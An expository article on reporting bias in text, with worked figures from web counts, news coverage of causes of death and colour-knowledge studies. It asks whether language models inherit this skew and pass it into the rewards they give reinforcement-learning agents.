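# Reporting bias in text and its effect on language-model rewards for agents

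## What reporting bias is and how language models reward agents

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. People rarely write about planes landing safely, but a single crash can fill newspapers for weeks. Someone who knew about flying only from text would likely overestimate how often planes crash. A language model is in much the same position because it is a program that learns to predict text from a very large amount of it.

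Researchers now use language models to train other programs, called agents, which act in a game or simulation and learn from a numerical reward. The language model's output determines, directly or indirectly, what earns the reward. The skew in the text could therefore affect the rewards, and an agent might be rewarded for events that make a good story but not for the dull routine that keeps it alive. It is unclear how strongly the skew affects agents in practice. Counting words is easy, but showing that the words changed an agent's behaviour requires training agents and comparing them carefully.

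### Why people leave things out

Work on language models mostly takes the term "reporting bias" from Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, a 2013 paper for people who build programs that collect general knowledge from text. Such programs usually treat a claim that appears often as probably true. Gordon and Van Durme doubted that this works for ordinary facts. One of their examples is Cyc, a large knowledge base that once produced the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that era in its entries were famous.

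The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) described talk as a cooperative activity in which speakers follow rules that their listeners can count on. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. The second part produces reporting bias, though Grice himself had doubts about it, since too much information may only waste time and his separate maxim of relevance might already cover the case. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025), a test of small language models, gives an example in which Thomas is asked who his neighbour is and replies that it is Mr. Tom, who lives in a house. The listener already assumed that Mr. Tom lives in a house, so mentioning it adds nothing useful. People seldom write such things down, and *The World of an Octopus* (2021) argues that this habit affects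 nearly every dataset that contains text.

Gordon and Van Durme add a second cause, which is that people want to be interesting. Rarity alone doesn't get an event reported. A scratch on somebody's left arm may be less common than a pregnancy, but nobody reports it because it doesn't matter to anyone. A report on a forest fire covers the homes and the people and mostly leaves out the chipmunks. Writers also mention some ordinary facts when readers care about them.

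Upkeep means repeated routine actions, such as eating or repairing, that keep an agent able to continue. It matters a great deal, but writers have little reason to mention it because everybody expects it. If any actions are written about less than their importance warrants, upkeep should be among them.

Collecting more text does not fix reporting bias, because writers consistently omit the same kinds of information. *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues) gives the example of a football story that names the winner but never says that the other team lost. Writers leave this out every time because readers can infer it. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about photo captions. People are far more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many people are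 standing behind the field, and collecting more captions does not change this.

Skewed text can still support correct beliefs if the learner knows something about how the skew arose. Sorower and colleagues built a model in which writers tend to omit whatever follows from a fact they have already mentioned, then ran the model backwards to learn rules from incomplete text. They tested it on artificial game reports, all of which left out some facts. The learned rules reconstructed every fact for 41% of the test games, whose reports were just as incomplete.

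### Frequency times reporting rate

A simple model is enough for most of what follows. Write F(e) for how often an event e really happens, and R(e) for its reporting rate, the average number of written mentions per occurrence. The number of mentions M(e) is then

$$M(e) = F(e) \times R(e)$$

and for two events a and b

$$\frac{M(a)}{M(b)} = \frac{F(a)}{F(b)} \times \frac{R(a)}{R(b)}$$

The relative frequency of two events in text matches their actual relative frequency only when both are reported at the same rate. In an invented example, players of a survival game eat 5,000 meals and kill one dragon over a hundred games. One meal in a thousand is mentioned in a forum post, which gives 5 mentions, while the dragon kill gets 20. The forum therefore mentions dragon kills four times as often as meals, although meals are 5,000 times as common in the game. The reporting rate for dragon kills is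 20,000 times the rate for meals, so the forum overstates their frequency relative to meals by that factor.

The model has a more careful relative in research on images. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, wanted to learn what is in a picture from captions that leave most of it out. They split the probability of a mention into two parts: whether the thing is present, and whether a person would mention it given that it is (or isn't) present. If people never mention absent things, this reduces to

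$$P(\text{mentioned}) = P(\text{present}) \times P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{present})$$

which is frequency times reporting rate for a single caption. Their example is the colour yellow. People call a yellow Vespa yellow, and they don't bother with yellow bananas. One difference is worth keeping in mind: a probability stops at 1, whereas a reporting rate doesn't, since one dramatic event can generate thousands of articles.

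The simple version can't account for mentions of things that never happen, because multiplying any reporting rate by a frequency of zero gives zero. Fiction and idiom produce such mentions (Gordon and Van Durme's example is pigs flying). The reporting rate also varies with genre. Sports pages over-report sport, and a forum post about a game presumably mentions food at a different rate from a beginner's guide to the same game. The rate that matters for a language model is therefore some mix of the rates across all its training text, and nobody outside the company that trained it is likely to know that mix.

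### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is a way of training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a game. It picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its rule for picking actions is its policy. One run from start to end, for example one game, is an episode. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode with later ones scaled down:

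$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. In a delivery task from *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), the agent gets +30 for each object it delivers and −1 for every time step. An agent that delivers one object on its twentieth step and then stops earns 10 points before discounting. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 30 that is a hundred steps away counts for about 11 now.

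Under this scheme, an agent can learn upkeep such as eating even if the reward ignores it. An agent that starves at step 200 collects no reward from step 201 onwards, so training can teach it to eat to keep collecting rewards. This incentive is weaker when starvation is far off, because later rewards are discounted, and an agent that rarely comes across food may never learn to eat.

Most games have a built-in reward, such as the score. Designers often add another, called an intrinsic reward, because the built-in one may arrive too rarely for the agent to learn from. When a language model is used to reward an agent, it usually supplies this added reward.

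### How a language model supplies the reward

A language-model reward is a training signal that comes from a language model's judgments, similarity scores or suggested goals. In one common method the model compares two captions, short texts that each describe an observation, and either picks the better one or declines to choose. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, set out the step from choices to numbers. A separate reward model learns a value r for each observation, so that the probability of the first beating the second matches the language model's choices as closely as possible:

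$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{e^{r(o_1)}}{e^{r(o_1)} + e^{r(o_2)}}$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the two values. A gap of about 1.1 means that the first observation is preferred three times out of four. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used the method in the dungeon game NetHack, with the game's own messages as captions. This was the only kind of reward that worked in all four domains of the 2024 comparison, which were web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and simulated robot control.

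The model can also score one event, or a whole run, directly. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a survey, credits Kwon and colleagues with the first study to use a large language model for designing an agent's reward. Their prompt, described in *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), joins four pieces of text: a description of the task, the user's objective, the outcome of the episode, and a question asking whether the outcome meets the objective. A small piece of code turns the answer into a reward. The user can state the objective in words or give examples of it, such as examples of a negotiator with a versatile style. In other designs, the model assigns a number to a single observation. In others, the model writes a program that computes the reward from the game's internal variables, so the model itself never processes what the agent does.

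Matching an observation to a text needs no answer from the model at all. The model turns the observation into a list of numbers, u, and the text that describes the goal into another list, v. The reward is how closely the two point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

For screens and camera images, the designer needs a vision-language model, which is trained on images or video together with text. The similarity reward takes little compute, but it performed worst of the four kinds of reward that Klissarov and colleagues compared in 2024.

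Finally, the language model can choose the agent's goals. The Motif paper by Klissarov and colleagues describes a 2023 method by Du and colleagues in which the language model proposes goals, and the agent earns reward when the caption of its observation is similar to the text of a goal. The model's list of goals determines what counts as worth doing, and the similarity score only checks whether the agent did it.

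### From text to behaviour

The chain therefore runs from the world to text, then to the model, the reward and finally behaviour, and the skew can shrink or grow at every link. A model need not inherit the skew in text. Kamath and colleagues recall the standard worry that text mentions murder more often than breathing and so leads a model to treat murder as more likely. But Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked large models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. People can have the same problem as models. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points to studies of blind people, whose beliefs about the colours of animals match the limited information in what sighted people say.

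People often skip over the third link, which runs from a mistaken belief about frequency to a mistaken value. A model can badly overestimate how common murder is and still prefer a caption about a quiet afternoon to one about a murder. For the skew to reach the reward, the model's judgment of what is good has to depend on what text covers heavily. This could plausibly happen if written accounts of success in a game dwell on the boss fight and leave out the forty meals before it, so the model learns to connect boss fights with winning and learns little about meals. It could also happen if the model treats salience, the quality of standing out and being easy to describe, as a sign of importance.

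Salience is still a reasonable sign of importance, because people write more about what they care about. Gordon and Van Durme themselves suggest that textual frequency could help steer a program towards the conclusions that matter. A reward that gives more weight to heavily reported events will often be decent.

It is also hard to tell from the rewards whether a model is recognising progress or favouring events that people tend to mention. In a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, Klissarov and colleagues (2024) found that the learned reward rose when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door. They reasonably interpreted this as the model recognising progress, but anyone telling the story would also mention the key and the door. The result fits both explanations, and only a task in which progress consists of steps too dull for people to mention could separate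 them.

Reporting bias can affect a language-model reward at three points. The first is events that produce no text. If the reward depends on captions, steps without one are indistinguishable, and NetHack shows a message on only about 10% to 20% of its screens. This under-reporting comes from the game's programmers, so an unbiased language model would not fix it. The second is the model's judgment of events that do have captions. The third is the model's choice of goals, which seems most closely tied to how often things are written about, because the model proposes goals by generating text and is more likely to generate what is common in its training text. This argument is based on how these models work, and it needs testing.

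### Rival causes

If an agent chases dramatic events and neglects its upkeep, reporting bias could be the cause, but so could at least three other factors.

One confound is length. A model that compares two captions might favour the longer one just because it is longer, and dramatic events tend to get longer descriptions. A fair test would have to describe the dull event and the dramatic one in the same number of words.

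The prompt can also explain an agent's behavior. Motif's regular prompt includes hints about killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the dungeon. If the resulting agent kills monsters, the hints are enough to explain it, without reporting bias in internet text. A prompt without such hints gives a cleaner comparison, and the Motif team ran one.

Then there are the terms that designers add to encourage novelty. Count normalisation divides a reward by a power of the number of times the same event has already occurred in the episode. The 2024 paper gives the form used for NetHack, where N is the count and the power β is 3:

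$$r(o) \propto \frac{r_{\text{model}}(o)}{N(o)^{\beta}}$$

The tenth time an event occurs, its reward is a thousandth of what it was the first time. Even if the event repeated forever, the total reward would be only about 1.2 times the first one. Upkeep is repetitive by definition, so this term removes nearly all reward for it after the first few meals, even if the language model ranked eating above everything else in the game. Removing the term doesn't always remove the push for novelty. Klissarov and colleagues also tried replacing it with a prompt that steers the language model away from repetitive sequences, in which case the push reaches the agent through the model's own judgment.

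## How far written frequency departs from real frequency

We can count how often a large collection of text mentions an event, but we usually don't know how often the event really happens, because nobody keeps count of things like breaths. Gordon and Van Durme therefore did not try to estimate how widespread the bias is. They chose cases where the real frequencies are recorded or obvious, and checked whether the frequencies in text were even close.

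### Counting words and claims

Their main source was Google's counts of short word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. Where they could, they compared these with counts from Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims such as "A person may hug a person". Knext had collected 73 million distinct claims from news, blogs, Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's books and two standard collections of English, and had recorded how often it extracted each one.

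| Pair | Web mentions | Ratio | Times Knext learned it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eyes / spleen | 18,455,030 / 47,216 | 391 | 934,721 / 1,568 | 596 |
| murdered / breathed | 2,843,529 / 725,034 | 3.9 | 16,890 / 41,215 | 0.4 |
| was late / was on time | 368,922 / 23,997 | 15 | 31,168 / 14 | 2,226 |
| inhaled / exhaled | 984,613 / 168,985 | 5.8 | 5,617 / 4,052 | 1.4 |

Eyes and spleens make the clearest comparison because nearly everyone has both. A person has two eyes and one spleen, so text that reflected real frequency would mention eyes about twice as often as spleens. It would mention inhaling and exhaling equally often, and the gap between those two may arise partly because inhaling smoke or fumes is worth writing about.

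The murder figure is not very solid, because Knext's counts reverse it. Gordon and Van Durme attribute this at least partly to Knext discarding claims about murder when the sentence doesn't say who the victim was. The reversal barely affects the conclusion, though. People take thousands of breaths a day, so if text followed real frequency, both ratios of murder to breathing would be tiny fractions.

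The web count for "was late" presumably includes sentences that aren't about people, like "it was late and we went home". Knext's count covers only claims about people, and the gap there is far wider. Nobody measured how often people are really late, so this comparison assumes that they are on time more often than not.

Most races have at least as many losers as winners, yet "won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. A win is therefore reported at least 6.3 times as often as a loss, relative to how often each happens. In a race with ten runners, nine of whom lose, the factor is 57. Neutral phrases such as "entered the race" appear only 22,512 times in total, so embarrassment about losing doesn't fully explain the gap. The Academy Awards show the same pattern, with 15,098 mentions of winning and 4,551 of being nominated, even though a nomination is an honour.

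Frequent repetition also does little to make a claim more trustworthy. When people rated 480 of Knext's claims, they found those it had extracted at least twice more acceptable than those it had extracted once, but further repetition made almost no difference.

### A worked example: crashes

Transport is one area where governments do count events. Gordon and Van Durme set US crash figures for 2006 beside the web counts for phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident". Per mile travelled, their figures make a car crash about 200 times as likely as a plane crash. They point out that motorcycle crashes nevertheless get less than half as many mentions as plane crashes. Dividing mentions by crashes gives a rough reporting rate for each:

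| Type | US crashes, 2006 | Web mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

On these figures, the reporting rate for plane crashes is about 18,000 times that for car crashes, which is implausibly high.

The division is flawed because the crash counts cover one year in one country, while web pages from 2006 discuss crashes from many decades and from all over the world. This mismatch probably exaggerates the rate for planes more than the rate for cars, which would distort the ratio between them. People still write about famous air disasters decades later, while a collision on a local road drops out of the news within days.

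The figure of 83 is also doubtful. The table's definition, any event in which a plane was damaged, should include small private planes, but the 83 very likely covers commercial flights only. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. General Aviation Safety Data* (2012) lists 1,523 accidents for 2006 in general aviation, which is roughly all civil flying outside the airlines and air taxis. For commercial flying, the National Transportation Safety Board's *Annual Statistics Show Continued Improvement in Aviation Safety* (2007) gives preliminary counts of 31 accidents among major carriers, 54 among on-demand operators and 3 among commuter lines. The total is 88, which is close to 83.

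A page about a "plane crash" can concern a private plane, so the crash count should include private accidents. Adding them gives 1,606 crashes and about 376 mentions per crash, which is about 930 times the rate for car crashes. This correction lowers the original ratio by about 95%. The mentions and crash counts still cover different years and countries, but that mismatch would have to be enormous to explain the remaining difference. Even if the plane mentions covered ten times as many crashes as the United States had that year, and the car mentions covered only that year's U.S. crashes, the ratio would still be about 93.

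### News coverage and causes of death

News allows a closer comparison because articles are dated and governments record causes of death. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) covers 15 causes that accounted for 76% of US deaths in 2023. It compares each cause's share of those deaths with its share of that year's articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website.

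Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together got more than half. Homicide's share of articles in the *New York Times* was 43 times its share of deaths. Heart disease caused 29% of deaths but got 2.8% of the articles, so a homicide death got roughly 450 times as much coverage in the paper as a death from heart disease. The three outlets divided their coverage in much the same way despite their political differences.

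The counting rule makes the skew in these numbers look somewhat larger. A methods note also called *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025) explains that an article counted only if it mentioned the cause several times. This often cut the number of articles by half or more. It also further reduced the already small coverage of cancer, stroke and Alzheimer's, mostly by removing obituaries, which are one of the few places where newspapers report ordinary deaths. The choice of outlets mattered less. A rerun on more than 200 US news sources gave similar shares, with more coverage of cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less of terrorism.

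The figure for terrorism is the most striking and the least reliable. Terrorism's share of *New York Times* coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths. This ratio is similar to the uncorrected one for plane crashes only by coincidence, but both have the same weakness. The article count includes terrorism in foreign conflicts, whereas the death count covers only the 16 people killed in the United States. With so few deaths, a single attack can also change the ratio a great deal. An earlier version of *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Ritchie, 2019) put the ratio for terrorism far lower, at almost 4,000, although its homicide ratio of 31 was reasonably close to the later one.

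Calvin Isch's *Death in the news* measures articles per death over a longer period. It covers 14 risks from 1999 to 2020 and 823,406 articles from major US outlets, according to Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. Isch reports one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Homicide thus received about 100 times as much coverage per death as heart disease, compared with roughly 450 times in the 2023 data. The studies used different years, outlets and keywords, so the size of the skew is uncertain within a factor of several, but its direction is clear. Isch also found that coverage of a risk rises slightly when more people die of it, with changes in deaths explaining about 2% of the changes in coverage.

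Skewed coverage of risks does not necessarily distort people's beliefs about them. The psychologist Pachur re-examined three studies of how people judge causes of death. According to a press release from Technische Universität München, he found that whether people over- or underestimated a risk did not depend on how dramatic the cause of death was. Deaths among the people they knew mattered more. A language model trained only on text has no acquaintances whose deaths could help correct for skewed coverage.

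### What makes people mention something

Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses about what raises or lowers the reporting rate. They support them with examples and don't test them.

The first is Grice's point again, that people seldom state what everyone expects. People rarely say "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because paying for a book implies owning it. They do say "I crashed my car. It was totalled", because the crash might have left only a dent.

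People also report unsurprising things that they value, so expectation can't fully explain what they write about. In one of Gordon and Van Durme's examples, brown hair is extremely common, but a writer may well mention it when describing someone because readers want to know what the person looks like. Surprise still raises the reporting rate for red hair. In the web counts, "brown hair" appears 594,997 times and "red hair" 382,989 times. If brown hair were ten times as common as red (an invented figure), the reporting rate for red hair would be about 6.4 times the rate for brown.

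Two other hypotheses are that writers leave out trivial facts, like the scratched arm, and that reporting rates differ by genre, as in the sports pages. The last hypothesis is that people almost never write down some knowledge because they are born with it or learn it by handling things before they can talk. Examples are that solid objects keep their shape and that nobody can grab what is out of reach. Such facts have close to zero mentions, so reweighting the text can't recover them.

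The link between mentions and value matters most for rewards because it makes text frequency a usable guide to importance. In Gordon and Van Durme's example, a program told that John is a person could conclude that he has skin cells, which is certain but useless. Text frequency would steer it towards guessing that he has a job and lives somewhere. A designer who corrected the text so that every event appeared as often as it really happens would lose that guidance, and the agent's reward might then favour events that are common but unimportant.

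One difficulty with using the reporting rate as a guide to value is that it also depends on how surprising an event is. People rarely write about breathing, though few things matter more to them, because it almost always goes well. Upkeep is underreported for the same reason. How often events are mentioned is a fair guide to their relative value only when they are about equally expected, like burnt homes and dead chipmunks in a forest fire.

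The other difficulty is that people write a lot about some events, such as murders and plane crashes, because they dread them. Isch scored the tone of articles from −10 to 10 and found that coverage of sensational risks was more negative than coverage of chronic illness. A count of mentions doesn't record tone, so it can show that an event has high stakes but not whether an agent should seek or avoid it. A language model that processes the whole sentence may be able to tell which. Its more likely mistake is then to overrate dramatic, welcome events, such as winning a race, and underrate the training that came before.

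### Recovering what people leave out

Ordinary facts are rarely the main point of a sentence, so Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for them elsewhere in the sentence, such as in its presuppositions, the things the speaker takes for granted. For example, "Both my legs hurt" only makes sense if the speaker has two legs, and a program can infer from it that people normally have two legs.

Other facts that people rarely state can be inferred from sentences about failed expectations. The "but" in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only because dropped glasses often break. Such sentences can also show how often something normally happens. For example, "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep at least once a day.

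Stating something explicitly can also imply that it is unusual. "The tree had no branches" suggests that trees usually have them. This kind of inference is harder to use when the exception leaves several possibilities open. Mentioning a blue pencil implies that pencils aren't always blue, but doesn't indicate that many are yellow.

None of this removes the skew. Gordon and Van Durme say they have no complete solution, and even in phrases that only identify a thing, "plane that crashed" is far more common than "plane that landed". They also suggest counting only distinct sentences, so that repeatedly copied song lyrics don't count as new evidence. Their other suggestions are to ask people how often things happen and to sample video, which can show the routine actions that nobody describes.

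Reports of failed expectations are the most promising source of evidence about upkeep. Players rarely write that they ate, but they may well complain that they starved because they forgot to eat. Such a complaint includes both the routine and the reason for it, which a count of reported meals would miss. Neural language models, which researchers later tested on several of Gordon and Van Durme's items, learn from whole passages, so they could in principle learn that eating matters from stories about starving.

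## Whether language models correct or amplify the skew

A language model could undo some of this skew by combining evidence from millions of passages, or exaggerate it by relying too heavily on whatever text mentions most. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested five language models, some in more than one size. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but later studies build on them.

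### Lifetime actions and model scores

Shwartz and Choi listed about twenty things that people do or that happen to them, and used published statistics to estimate how often each occurs in an average American life. A person takes 23,040 breaths a day, or about 660 million in a lifetime. One death in 229 is a murder, so there are 0.00437 murders per life. To measure how often each appears in text, they used the same Google web counts as Gordon and Van Durme and looked for verbs in phrases such as "person is".

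Shwartz and Choi got the models' figures from word completion. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in missing words, so the researchers gave them sentences like "The person is ___" and recorded the probability of each verb. GPT-2 learns to predict the next word, so they had it continue the sentence instead. They then rescaled the figures from each source to sum to 1, so each figure is an action's share of that source's total.

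To compare these shares with the real ones, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_e P(e) \ln \frac{P(e)}{Q(e)}$$

P(e) is the action's share in real life, and Q(e) is its share in the text or the model. The result is zero when the two match, and it grows when an action with a large share in P has a small share in Q. Suppose a game character spends 90% of its actions on eating and 10% on fighting. The result is 0.37 for a model that puts both at 50% and 1.76 for one that swaps the two shares.

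The web counts were at a distance of 2.94 from real life, compared with 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models amplify the bias in text, mostly because they overestimate very rare events.

The distances are a poor measure of that overestimation. The formula weights each action by its real share, and thinking, breathing and blinking make up about 89% of the real total. Murder's real share is under two in a trillion, so overrating it affects the result only by lowering the estimated shares of common actions. More than half of the real total also comes from an estimate of 50,000 thoughts a day, which is hard to take seriously as a count.

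The paper's published distances also don't all match the shares in its appendix. Putting those shares into the formula gives 3.09 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for GPT-2, close to the published values, but only if blinking is left out. Both models gave blinking a share of zero, which would make the distance infinite. The same calculation gives about 2.6 for the web counts and 1.6 for BERT. (The appendix has no row for talking, so the calculation assigns it the remaining share.) If the appendix is right, BERT was closer to reality than the web text was, and only RoBERTa and GPT-2 were further away.

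Ratios between single actions are easier to interpret. The next table uses the appendix to show how often each routine action occurs, or how highly it scores, for every murder:

| Action | Real life | Web text | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | about 150 billion | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Eating | about 20 million | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| Sleeping | about 6.6 million | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

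The count for murder includes the word "killed", which also covers accidents and wars, so the ratios in text and models are somewhat too low, but that can't account for errors of this size. The models clearly inherited the skew, and all of them badly underestimated upkeep such as eating and sleeping. Any correction or amplification is much smaller than the skew itself. The models' ratios differ from the text's by a factor of a few in either direction, while both are wrong by a factor of millions.

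### Dramatic outcomes

Shwartz and Choi also tested how models predict the outcomes of events. They took short events from COPA, a set of multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, and had models continue them after the words "As a result". For a man turning on a faucet, the oldest model, GPT, generated a continuation in which the water ran in a steady stream. A small GPT-2 produced "the fire broke out", and the largest GPT-2 produced a continuation in which the man's blood was sprayed everywhere.

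Those two GPT-2 continuations came from random sampling, which sometimes picks improbable words. The parking-ticket example is stronger evidence because it came from beam search, which looks for highly probable text. The man is arrested in the continuations from both sizes of GPT-2, but pays for the ticket in the one from GPT. These are a few chosen examples, so they can't show how often the models produced dramatic continuations.

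The multiple-choice scores cover a full set of questions, and they were poor. Always choosing the more common answer position would have been right 55% of the time. The GPT models scored between 58% and 61%, and the larger version of XLNet scored 43%. Models this close to guessing have little reliable knowledge of either dramatic or ordinary outcomes.

In the same test, Shwartz and Choi tried Gordon and Van Durme's idea of learning from failed expectations. They added sentences such as "Yet, for some reason, she did not lose her appetite", which should sound natural only if losing her appetite was the expected result. Accuracy usually fell. The models often accepted such a sentence even when it denied the wrong answer, because their judgments depended mostly on whether its words belonged together and little on "not". The sentences were supplied at question time, so models may still learn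 about upkeep from stories about starvation during training. But a model that is barely affected by "not" would have difficulty learning much from "he did not eat, so he died".

### Why a completion score is a weak measure of belief

Shwartz and Choi warn that these scores don't represent real-world frequency or probability. If writers follow "The person is" with "killed" more often than with "breathing", a model that predicts text perfectly should give "killed" the higher score. Such a model could still contain the information that everybody breathes.

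Grammar and phrasing also make it hard to treat the models' answers as estimates of what people usually do. GPT-2's top verbs for "The person ___" were "let", "see" and "make", and it gave the same verbs for "The person is ___", where they are ungrammatical. BERT's top answers changed from winning and dying for the first sentence to "killed" and "married" for the second.

*Event knowledge in large language models*, the study of event plausibility mentioned earlier, compares sentences that contain the same words in different roles, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Across its five models and two main types of sentence, the scores of the plausible and implausible versions correlated at between 0.57 and 0.95, so much of a sentence's score came from its words, regardless of who did what to whom. Human ratings of the same pairs showed no positive correlation.

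*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) found the same weakness when it tested several ways of extracting probabilities from models on eighty Bayesian networks. Estimates taken from raw word probabilities were worse than random guesses, but a better method of questioning the models produced meaningful estimates. A biased completion score is therefore weak evidence of a biased belief. A reward designer who asks a model to compare two captions may get quite different results from one who uses its raw word probabilities.

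### The dispute about colour

Colour is simpler to test because people largely agree on what colour a carrot is. In one test, Shwartz and Choi had models fill in colour words removed from Wikipedia sentences. BERT and RoBERTa were right between 49% and 56% of the time, and further training on such sentences raised this to around 70%. But the correct answers came from Wikipedia, which has its own reporting bias. In their data, the most common colour for a banana was green. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had copied the skew more closely.

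*The World of an Octopus* makes this criticism and uses people's ratings instead of Wikipedia. Paid workers rated how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. The dataset, CoDa, separates objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, from those with a few, such as apples, and those that can be almost any colour, such as shirts. As reporting bias predicts, in Google's collection of books a colour word came directly before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be almost any colour.

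The study then tested 14 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT. It used rank correlation, where 100 means that two sources put the colours in the same order and 0 means no relation. The models' correlation with the book counts was about 63, but with human ratings it was only 40 to 43. On average, the models were slightly further from the human ratings than the book counts were, at least for objects with one or a few typical colours. But amplification was not universal even among these small models, since the best version of RoBERTa came closer to the human ratings than the book counts did for all three kinds of object.

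In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the test to shape, material, size and which objects appear together. Their dataset covers more than 5,000 subjects and takes most of its answers from labelled images. On colour, every model they compared agreed more closely with Wikipedia than with people, although the gap was smaller for models trained on images as well as text. This can lead to errors. In Wikipedia, for example, the most common colour for penguins is blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species.

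Zhang and colleagues found that larger models did no better, and concluded that the solution had to come from the data. They also found that the results depended heavily on the prompt. BERT predicted the right shape for 6.7% of objects with manually written prompts, and for 76.1% after an algorithm adjusted the prompts using training examples. Some of that gain may come from learning which shapes are common in the dataset, so it doesn't prove that BERT had already learned the right answers in pretraining. But 6.7% still seems a bad estimate of what BERT had learned.

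Liu and colleagues challenged the conclusion about size. They tested models as large as GPT-3, with roughly 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion. Earlier studies had mostly compared models with a few hundred million. Liu and colleagues used the CoDa ratings and a prompt beginning "It is known that most bananas have the color", then compared the probabilities of the 11 colours. In some runs, they first gave the model five solved examples.

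| Source | Most typical colour correct | Rank correlation with people | Rank correlation with book counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book counts | 36.3% | 44.2 | 100 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 55.5% | 43.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-3, five examples | 63.1% | 62.3 | 55.9 |
| PaLM, no examples | 42.6% | 46.0 | 66.3 |
| PaLM, five examples | 64.9% | 66.2 | 60.1 |

The improvement was largest for objects with one typical colour, where reporting bias should reduce accuracy most. GPT-3 was right 82.3% of the time with five examples and PaLM 80.8%, compared with 43.9% for the book counts. Liu and colleagues checked ten of PaLM's errors in this group and found only one clear mistake, a claim that picnic baskets are red.

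The comparison, if anything, favored the small models, because their earlier figures used the best of ten prompts for each object, while Liu and colleagues used a single prompt throughout. With that prompt, small models could drop to chance level.

Without examples in the prompt, both large models were more accurate, but their full ranking of colours still followed the book counts more closely than it followed people. With five examples, it followed people more closely. One explanation is that the examples make it clear that the question is about real bananas, not the next word in a book. If so, the models gained the knowledge from their size, but whether they used it depended on the prompt.

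Liu and colleagues also point out a weakness in how all the studies measured the text. The book counts include a colour word only when it comes directly before the object's name. Longer passages may well say that ripe bananas are yellow, and a large model can learn from them. The word "most" in the prompt may also help, because writers seldom use it for unusual colours. The large models may therefore have found the right answer in text that the counts ignored, which would still ease worries about the counts.

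### From colours to events

Colour is an easy case for a model that learns from images. Kamath and colleagues note that black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so the model can combine what it knows about "black" with what it knows about horses. They contrast this with "before a game" and "before an exam", which look nothing alike. Their argument concerns images, but events in text seem to pose a similar difficulty, because knowing how often people eat doesn't help much in estimating how often they repair a roof.

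A colour test also has 11 possible answers, one of which is usually right wherever the object is, whereas event frequencies vary enormously and depend on who is acting and where. An agent may need to eat every few minutes in one game and never in another. The colour results show that a large model can recover an unstated fact, but they don't establish whether it can recover how often an event happens.

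*Event knowledge in large language models* comes closer to answering the question. It tested five models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences, one more plausible than the other. A model passed if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher score. When the other sentence described something impossible, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", the models passed 93% to 98% of the time. When it described something merely unlikely, such as a boy tutoring a nanny, they passed 74% to 84% of the time, while people passed 95% of the time. Larger models did better on the unlikely events but still did worse than people.

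The study used further sentences to test whether role swaps or rare words explained the models' errors. In one set, an actor won either an award or a battle, so no two people swapped roles. The models averaged 89% on this set, still well below the 99% for people. The set also used more common words than the main one, so rare vocabulary can't fully explain the errors.

The study proposes reporting bias as one explanation. Text almost never mentions laptops buying teachers, but it overreports unlikely events relative to how often they happen, so the models may learn to treat them as ordinary. This fits the results, but the study didn't test it by counting how often text describes the events in its sentences. Most models also got "The principal scolded the child" wrong, which reporting bias may not explain, since text probably doesn't contain more children scolding principals than the reverse.

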